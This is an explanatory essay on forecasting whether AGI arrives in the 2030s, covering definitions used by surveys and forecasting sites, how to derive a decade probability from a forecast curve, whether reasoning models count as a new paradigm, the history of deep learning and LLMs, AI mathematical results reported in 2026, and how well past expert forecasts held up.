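# Forecasting whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s when AI paradigms change fast

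## What is being forecast, and what counts as a new paradigm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, found that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets and models that project trends in computing power centred on the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers cited in the report gives 2047 for one version of the question and 2116 for another.

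Forecasters disagree partly because they define AGI differently. They also disagree about whether today's methods can get there at all, and about how much AI systems will speed up AI research. Many of them reason from trends, which assumes that the AI of ten years from now will descend from the AI of today. That assumption has a poor record. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, transformed the field in the ten years after 2012. Large language models (LLMs), large neural networks trained first to predict text and then to be useful, transformed it again in the years after 2018. Few people took either method seriously beforehand. Anyone who makes a confident claim about AI in 2036 has to explain why the next ten years should be easier to foresee.

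### Three definitions of AGI

The longest-running surveys of AI researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. It defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. This is a very demanding standard, because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as accountancy.

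*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must therefore outperform very good lawyers and engineers, but it need not do manual work, and running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute's standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records on short-range questions) forecasts when more than half of its members will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after the system first exists.

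Metaculus, a public forecasting site, needs criteria that someone can check. Its standing question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single software system that reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges converse with the machine in text, images and audio and try to expose it. Manifold uses the same wording for a prediction market of the same title. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car, and score highly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Longterm Wiki also cautions that a system that passes all of these tests might still be unable to hold down a job. As Sarma and colleagues point out, any platform that must settle its questions ends up with a narrower target than most people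 have in mind, and narrower targets probably make the forecast dates earlier.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports an October 2026 survey by the outlet Cybernews that used a looser definition. It described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the 103 researchers who answered, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The sample is tiny, but the result is a useful warning that some researchers consider AGI's arrival a past event rather than something to forecast for the 2030s.

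### How far the definition moves the date

In a single survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two questions seem to describe the same event. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

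Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising and suggested some possible explanations, but did not claim to know its cause. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only the people asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about concrete cases may make automation seem harder. Some people may also have imagined actual adoption, although the instructions told them not to. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the full-automation figure as one that requires economic deployment.

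The gap persisted in the next round of the survey, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the forecast for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the forecast for the automation of all occupations to 2098, still 56 years apart. The analysis covers 1,580 respondents from nearly 20,000 invitations, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

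Small changes in a threshold can affect a forecast almost as much as a change of concept. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI could automate a given share of the tasks that humans do for pay. The median answer was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. The threshold also matters on Metaculus, where forecasters at the end of October 2025 expected the first general AI system in June 2033, but expected the easier milestone in the user Anthony's question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), in October 2027.

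Even when the definition is fixed, the forecast depends on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would exist by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities, which counted from 2023 means 2040 and 2057. Nobody knows which format produces the better forecast. A gap of ten years between two surveys may therefore be due to wording alone.

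Predicting when AI will be able to do most jobs is also different from predicting when it will actually do them. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance that it arrives by 2034. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. A technologist who predicts AGI in 2034 and an economist who predicts a fairly ordinary labour market in 2040 could therefore both be right.

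Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions after agreeing on terms, so the disagreement is not only about definitions.

### From a median to a probability for the 2030s

A probability distribution over dates describes a forecaster's belief better than a single year does. It gives, for each year, the chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year. F(2035), for example, is the chance of arrival by the end of 2035. F cannot fall from one year to the next, and it need not ever reach 100%, since AGI may never come. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%, and the 25th percentile is the year in which it reaches 25%.

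Alexander puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median is seven years after the 25th percentile and eleven years before the 75th. Forecasts are often skewed this way because there is a limit to how soon AGI could arrive but not to how late.

The chance that AGI arrives in the 2030s is the chance that it has arrived by the end of the decade, less the chance that it arrived before the decade began:

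P(2030s) = F(2039) − F(2029)

Linear interpolation between Alexander's three points gives a probability of roughly 61% by the end of 2039 and 32% by the end of 2029. His chance for the 2030s is therefore about 29%, although his median falls in the middle of the decade. The 2023 researcher survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so its median falls after the 2030s, but the same crude interpolation still gives the decade about 20%.

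A forecaster can become more confident that AGI is near and therefore less confident that it will arrive in the 2030s. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 70% chance by the end of 2039. The chance that it arrives in the 2030s is the difference, 50%. After a year of rapid progress, they raise the two figures to 55% and 85%. Their median arrival date moves from the middle of the 2030s to before 2030, and the chance that AGI arrives in the 2030s falls to 30%.

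If a forecaster shifts the whole probability curve for AGI's arrival one year earlier, the 2030s gain the probability that was on 2040 and lose the probability that was on 2030. Once the forecaster considers 2030 more likely than 2040, further shifts lower the probability that AGI arrives in the 2030s. Without the rest of the curve, we therefore cannot tell from news that "timelines have shortened" whether arrival in the 2030s has become more or less likely.

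The chance that AGI arrives in the 2030s *if* it has not come by the end of 2029 is a separate quantity, equal to P(2030s) divided by 1 − F(2029). For the imaginary forecaster, the revision raises this conditional probability from 62.5% to about 67%, even though it lowers the plain probability. Someone planning today needs the plain probability and would switch to the conditional one if 2030 began without AGI.

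Published percentiles can rest on an easily missed assumption that AGI will arrive by some date. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI, as judged by the panel, will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% puts the overall chance by 2039 closer to 20% than 25%, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until some years after 2050.

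Survey researchers also combine individual forecasts in different ways. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves, so their 2047 is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports the median answer.

### A new paradigm or an evolution of the present one

Forecasts that project trends rely heavily on two measures, compute and time horizons. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR gave an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Recent time horizons all come from LLMs, which raises the question of what would count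 as a different kind of system.

A paradigm is the basic method that most leading AI research builds on at a given time. Deep learning has been one since about 2012, and LLMs, which are themselves built with deep learning, since about 2020. Developers had typically trained a separate network for each job, but with LLMs they began training one very large network on text and adapting it to many jobs. A new paradigm can therefore keep much of the old one, so it is hard to decide how much has to change before a method counts as a new paradigm.

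In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a dividing line between the present paradigm and a new one. In the present paradigm, as they describe it, developers train a large transformer, the network design behind almost all LLMs, to predict human-written data. Developers then tune the model in several stages, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, and afterwards freeze its parameters, the numbers learned in training. In use, the model is helped by longer reasoning, retrieved documents and software tools.

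Genewein and colleagues call work that extends this recipe an *evolution*. Their examples include much longer working memory, learning that continues after release, and training in interactive environments. A *paradigm shift* would be a completely new architecture or way of optimising. Examples might include networks whose units fire in pulses, as brain cells do, or a system that learns by reinforcement from the beginning instead of by predicting text.

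This scale is clear only at its ends. Genewein and colleagues class a topic as an evolution based partly on whether a large research community already pursues it with frontier-scale models, so a shift is almost by definition something that few people are working on, which is one reason they think true shifts are nearly impossible to predict. Their examples also blur the distinction. They list explicit models of the world as a possible shift but robust internal world models as an evolution. They treat new architectures as the mark of a shift, yet they discuss Mamba, which does without the transformer's central mechanism, under evolutions.

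Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, are the case that matters most for forecasting. They are LLMs that developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Genewein and colleagues place step-by-step reasoning inside the present paradigm. A good argument for this is that a reasoning model starts as an ordinary LLM, with the same architecture and the same initial training on text.

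The counterargument is that reinforcement learning differs from text prediction in what a model can learn from it. Text prediction trains a model to imitate what people have written, while reinforcement learning can reward any route to a correct answer, including routes nobody has written down. Genewein and colleagues report that the later training stages, often built around reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to match and exceed the initial text training in compute. If using reinforcement learning from the start would count as a new paradigm, a model that gets most of its training that way is at least partway there.

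The size of an improvement is not enough to tell whether a method is a new paradigm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, although greater scale had not brought gradual improvement. Large gains can come from a change as small as a different prompt, and a new method may look unimpressive for years.

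Reasoning models seem slightly better described as an evolution of LLMs than as a new paradigm, though the case for this weakens as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. The choice affects any estimate of how often paradigms change. If reasoning models count as a new paradigm, LLMs in their original form led the field for about four years. Otherwise, LLMs have led it for about six years and have not yet been replaced.

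## How much did AI change in the years after 2012 and after 2018?

In 2025 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, based an argument about forecasting on the rapid rise of deep learning and LLMs. He was replying to a sceptic who expected AI to remain a tool for rote and tedious work for at least another decade. The sceptic reasoned that AI could not take over physicists' jobs without warning, because people at computational physics conferences would first see weaker systems greatly speeding up research.

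### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes replied that AI has recently changed too fast for this kind of reasoning to be safe. In steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before AlexNet, an image-recognition network of late 2012, deep learning was a backwater. In 2018, LLMs amounted to a paper or two.
2. By 2025, systems built with these methods could do things that a sensible sceptic in 2012 or 2018 would have called absurd.
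3. The weakness of earlier AI gave no warning of this. Until 2019, enthusiastic experts with the newest technology could not get AI to pass an eighth-grade science test, which is meant for pupils of 13 or 14.
4. Nobody has a good reason to think that AI research will be more predictable over the next few decades.
5. So neither the failings of today's AI nor the lack of a promising route to AGI can justify great confidence that AGI is decades away.

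Byrnes leaves the premise about the coming decades more or less unstated, but his conclusion needs it.

Byrnes supports the point about warnings with an imaginary forecaster in the year 2000. The forecaster pictures a future date when AI can solve FrontierMath problems (very hard mathematics questions), beat people on professional exams and fix most of the real software bugs in the SWE-bench collection. The forecaster concludes that AI must surely be able to pass a school science test ten years before that date. This would have sounded sensible, but it would have been wrong, because ten years before Byrnes wrote, there were no LLMs and AI handled language very badly. The sceptic's argument makes the same assumption as the forecaster's, that easy abilities must arrive long before hard ones.

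Byrnes objects to people who are at least 95% sure that AGI is over thirty years away. He has much less quarrel with someone who puts the chance at 50%. He thinks that "real AGI" is probably more than ten years off, counting from 2025, and that it will not be a foundation model, the class that includes LLMs. He therefore agrees with the sceptic about LLMs and the next ten years, and rejects only the sceptic's reasoning. His argument also applies to anyone who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2035, because progress that can speed up unexpectedly could also stall unexpectedly.

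Byrnes adds that the next change could happen faster than the last two because researchers now have far more chips, software and expertise. Others dispute how much of this would carry over to a new method.

### AlexNet

ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. The usual measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of photographs for which the right answer was not among a program's five best guesses. The winners had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network called AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3%. AlexNet made about 40% fewer errors than the runner-up, which had a rate of 26.2%, whereas the winning error rate had fallen by less than a tenth the year before.

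The basic design was more than twenty years old. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, to read handwritten digits in 1989. Krizhevsky and his colleagues built a much larger network, with about 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five or six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. They also used some newer techniques, such as switching off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the photographs.

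Byrnes calls deep learning before AlexNet a backwater, which is fair for computer vision but exaggerated for the field as a whole. Research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had already found that deep networks beat older methods of speech recognition, and published a joint paper about it in 2012. Byrnes also says that graphics chips were then devices for processing graphics, although scientists had been using them for other calculations for several years. Someone who followed speech recognition closely therefore had some warning, though hardly enough to foresee what came next. By 2017 the winning error rate on ImageNet was about 2.3%, and the organisers ended the contest.

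### The transformer, GPT-1 and BERT

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow and made it hard to connect words that were far apart. A transformer processes all the words together. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. This lets the word "it" draw information directly from a noun twenty words earlier. Vaswani and colleagues tested the design mainly on translation. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips,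 it beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure. The design mattered more because computers could do its calculations in parallel, which made much bigger networks practical.

In June 2018, Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI used a transformer to build GPT-1, the first GPT model. They trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books to predict each word from the words before it, adjusting its parameters to maximize the sum of log P(word | preceding words). This needs no labels, because the correct answer is always the next word in the text. They then trained the same network a little further on each of several tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence implies another. GPT-1 set new records on 9 of the 12 tasks they tried. It had 117 million parameters, tiny by later standards, but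 it showed that a single network could learn a lot about language from raw text and then adapt to particular tasks with few examples.

BERT followed in October 2018, from Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google. They hid about 15% of the words in a text and trained a transformer to fill them in, so that it could use the words on both sides of each gap. The larger version had 340 million parameters. It set records on 11 language tasks and raised the best score on GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding, by 7.7 points to 80.5. BERT was poor at writing text because it had learned to fill gaps rather than continue a passage, but most researchers built on it at first. The chatbots of the 2020s descend from GPT-1's approach, so even people who correctly predicted in 2018 that transformers trained on raw text would drive later progress could easily have chosen BERT's approach instead.

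"A paper or two" is therefore only a slight exaggeration. Earlier in 2018, other groups had published language models that were pre-trained on raw text but didn't use transformers, so some specialists already knew the general idea.

### The tests that AI failed until 2019

In 2016 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, ran a public contest to answer eighth-grade science questions, and the best entry got 59.3% right. In September 2019 Peter Clark and colleagues at the institute reported that their system Aristo, which relied heavily on BERT and a successor, RoBERTa, had scored more than 90% on New York State's eighth-grade science exam and more than 83% on the exam for the final year of school. Byrnes's date is right, with the reservation that Aristo answered only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, not the full exam that pupils take.

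A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed such sentences in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% right, when guessing would have got about 45%. Google researchers reached 63.7% on the standard set of 273 sentences in 2018. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute reached 90.1% in 2019 by training the language model RoBERTa on WinoGrande, a large new collection of similar problems.

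The same researchers also tested RoBERTa on WinoGrande, a harder set that they had filtered to remove sentences a program could solve from word associations alone. RoBERTa scored only 79.1%, against 94% for people. Some of the progress on the original sentences therefore probably came from clues their designers had not noticed. AI passed the original test in 2019 without acquiring all the common sense that the test was supposed to measure.

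### What AI could do by the end of 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest comparison with 2018 because the answers can be checked. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The best system at the time solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best systems. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections cannot account for a gap of that size.

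Unsolved problems are better evidence than a benchmark, because a model cannot have seen their answers in training. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a series of OpenAI announcements. In May 2026 the company announced that an LLM had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known question. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 706 results at once. OpenAI's results that autumn included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof, which they had not managed for other recent AI proofs.

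On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to almost all complex numbers s. The hypothesis says that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros control how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate.

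Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Kernels exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The kernel follows fixed logical rules rather than the statistical methods of an LLM, so the check is not simply one AI approving another's work.

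The next day the Lean community endorsed the proof. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem is exactly the statement in the library.
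- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

Human understanding of the proof is well behind. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's own guide to it runs to 265 pages and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an article on a Czech technology site, reports that other people have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, largely with the help of AI, but that nobody had completed an independent human review by the beginning of December. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata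 agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note on the argument's central logic on 2 December.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its million-dollar Millennium prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December (2026), the institute acknowledged the announcement of a formally verified proof and said it expected the road to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The delay is therefore little evidence about whether the proof is correct, and the machine checks make a logical mistake very unlikely.

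It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. Alpöge says that he pointed the work towards a promising approach and that Claude then went well beyond his own command of the mathematics. Konstantin Kakaes writes in *Transformation*, a weekly Quanta Magazine column, that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Mathematicians may also have been about to prove the result without AI. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with colleagues, although Understanding AI reports that they are still working through it.

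Results that no computer has fully checked deserve more caution. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a preprint by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI. He used GPT-6 Astra to propose a way to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. Other physicists have not verified the proposal, and some contest it. Even a proof in Lean can mislead if the formal statement does not mean what people think it means. Anthropic posted a proof on VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem that mathematicians have long believed to be different, but according to the accompanying paper, only AI readers had judged whether the formal and informal statements matched. For the Riemann hypothesis, human experts had settled that question before Claude began.

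| Task | 2012 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph (ImageNet) | 15.3% error | About 2.3% error (2017) | Too easy to separate leading systems |
| Eighth-grade science questions | No system could pass | No system could pass; 59.3% in the 2016 contest | Routine; over 90% since 2019 |
| Winograd schemas | Test newly proposed | 63.7% | Routine; 90% since 2019 |
| Formal proof | People write proofs and computers check them | Mostly the same | AI, with an expert guiding it, proves the Riemann hypothesis |
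| Housework | Robots vacuum floors; a research robot folds towels | Much the same | Research robots tidy unfamiliar rooms, with mistakes (2025) |

The row on formal proof shows the largest change. In September 2012 Georges Gonthier and his collaborators finished a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result in algebra proved in 1963. Putting the known proof into a form a computer could check took them six years. Alpöge and Claude found a new proof and formalised it in about six weeks.

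### What the comparison leaves out

AlexNet and GPT-1 show that AI can change completely in thirteen or seven years, but not how often it does, because they are famous for what followed them. Estimating how often would require a sample that also includes methods that looked equally promising but led to little, and the long periods in which little happened. For example, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method that still trains almost all neural networks, in 1986. Thirteen years later, American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, but most AI researchers had turned to other methods. Someone who predicted in 1986 that neural networks would transform AI by 1999 would have been wrong.

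The comparison also favours tasks with short written answers that can be marked reliably. These are the easiest tasks to measure and probably among the easiest to train for, because developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers. Understanding AI raises the possibility that systems able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics would struggle with tasks far from abstract fields like mathematics and coding, such as planning a wedding. Most jobs are more like planning a wedding, in that they involve unclear goals, other people, and mistakes that may not show for months.

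AI has improved much more slowly at physical work. In 2010, researchers at Berkeley had a robot that could fold towels it had never seen before, taking about 25 minutes per towel. In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence reported robots that could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they still made frequent mistakes. That is real progress over fifteen years, but far less than going from failing a school science test to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Self-driving cars also took a long time. Six of them finished a 2007 race through mock city streets organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, but Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open a taxi service without safety drivers to the general public until 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

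Slow progress in robotics matters little for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which excludes manual work. But the surveys by Grace and colleagues use an "every task" standard, for which progress in robotics is at least as relevant as progress in mathematics.

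## What did forecasters expect, and how wrong were they?

If Byrnes is right that AI is hard to foresee ten years ahead, past forecasters, including experts, should have made large errors. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI itself until AGI arrives, but many forecasters gave dates for smaller achievements, such as winning at Go, writing a school essay or reading X-rays, and some of those dates have passed. Few forecasts have resolved, which Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses, but those that have cover horizons from one year to fifty.

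### Forecasts from before deep learning

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong by at least forty years. His colleagues soon became more cautious. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists. About 70% of the answers put adult-level machine intelligence fifty or more years away, and those answers have held up so far.

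Later polls of people at AI events gave very different results depending on who attended. In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth College workshop that founded the field, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 100 said it would take more than fifty years or never happen. Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI, who were much more optimistic. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a third-grade exam, meant for nine-year-olds, by 2030. They gave the same chance that it would pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045.

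Even the enthusiasts expected AI to pass school exams later than it did. Aristo passed the multiple-choice part of a science exam for much older pupils in 2019, and by 2023 GPT-4 was doing well on university entrance exams. The enthusiasts also expected ten years to pass between the third-grade exam and the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is a lenient version of the test, but the gap was clearly much shorter than the enthusiasts expected.

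Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey, and 170 replied. The invitees were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a looser standard than the "every task" definition in later surveys. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. For the 29 respondents from the most-cited group, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

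Nothing since then contradicts these dates. A 10% chance of AGI by 2022 is consistent with its not having arrived by then, and if it comes in the 2030s, a median of 2040 will look very accurate.

The same people did much worse at foreseeing the method. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, and respondents could tick as many as they liked:

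| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Completely unknown methods | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

LLMs are neural networks trained on fast hardware with very large datasets. For each of these ingredients, more than 60% of respondents did not tick the box, although they could tick as many as they liked. AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest only weeks before the first questionnaires went out. A third of respondents ticked "completely unknown" methods, which was arguably the wisest choice, since the transformer would not be introduced for more than four years.

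Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the methods people selected and the dates they gave, so most respondents probably did not base their dates on a view of how AGI would be built. This complicates Byrnes's argument, because surprise about the method need not make such dates wrong. But it also means the experts' dates have little support, and if 2040 turns out to be about right, luck will be a plausible explanation.

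### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked researchers for dates that can now be checked. In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The combined forecast gave HLMI, in the "every task" sense, a 50% chance within 45 years. Respondents with first degrees from Asia put it 30 years away, while those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's answer, so there was no obvious group of better-informed experts to rely on.

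They also asked about 32 narrower milestones, each of which went to a random subset of at least 24 people. Some of the results, counting from the middle of 2016, are:

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2025 |
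| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | Early 2026 | 2022–23 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Arguable by late 2026 |

The Putnam contest is a very hard math exam for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the top student scored 90. The researchers were wrong by about 25 years on a 34-year forecast. The last row is less certain because its milestone requires AI to choose the theorems as well as prove them, without human guidance. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 come close to meeting it, more than thirty years ahead of the forecast.

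For the first few years, though, the survey looked excellent. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored it in June 2023, using only the half of the sample who had named a year for a given probability. Their median for the history essay was 2023, which was exactly right. Six milestones had come earlier than the median and six later, as they should if the medians were well calibrated, because an event should be as likely to fall before its median as after it. Only one result, the failure at Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range.

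Levermore (2023) scored the same forecasts more formally a few months earlier. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, compared with about 9 implied by the experts' probabilities. He also calculated their Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The experts had the overall pace about right, since they scored 0.21 but would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

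They were much worse at telling which tasks would come first. A forecaster who knew only that about 9 of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as the experts. Levermore found that the experts' forecasts beat the same forecasts with the dates shuffled among the milestones, which scored 0.31. He also rounded the experts' probabilities down, which made their score worse. The experts probably knew something about the order, but not much. AI had advanced faster than they expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

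The two scorers also disagreed about which milestones had been met. Alexander counted the history essay as achieved, while Levermore, writing a few months after the release of ChatGPT, did not. With so few milestones, a handful of judgements like this can make a good forecasting record look mediocre.

In summer 2022 the researchers repeated the survey with the same wording, and the forecasts were very inaccurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the new median and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% range. Some had already happened when the experts answered. An AI called Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the experts of 2022 expected this in 2027. Questions about milestones already reached may confuse people, so ChatGPT is a fairer test. It came out about three months after the survey closed and met five new milestones,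 which the experts had placed between four and ten years away.

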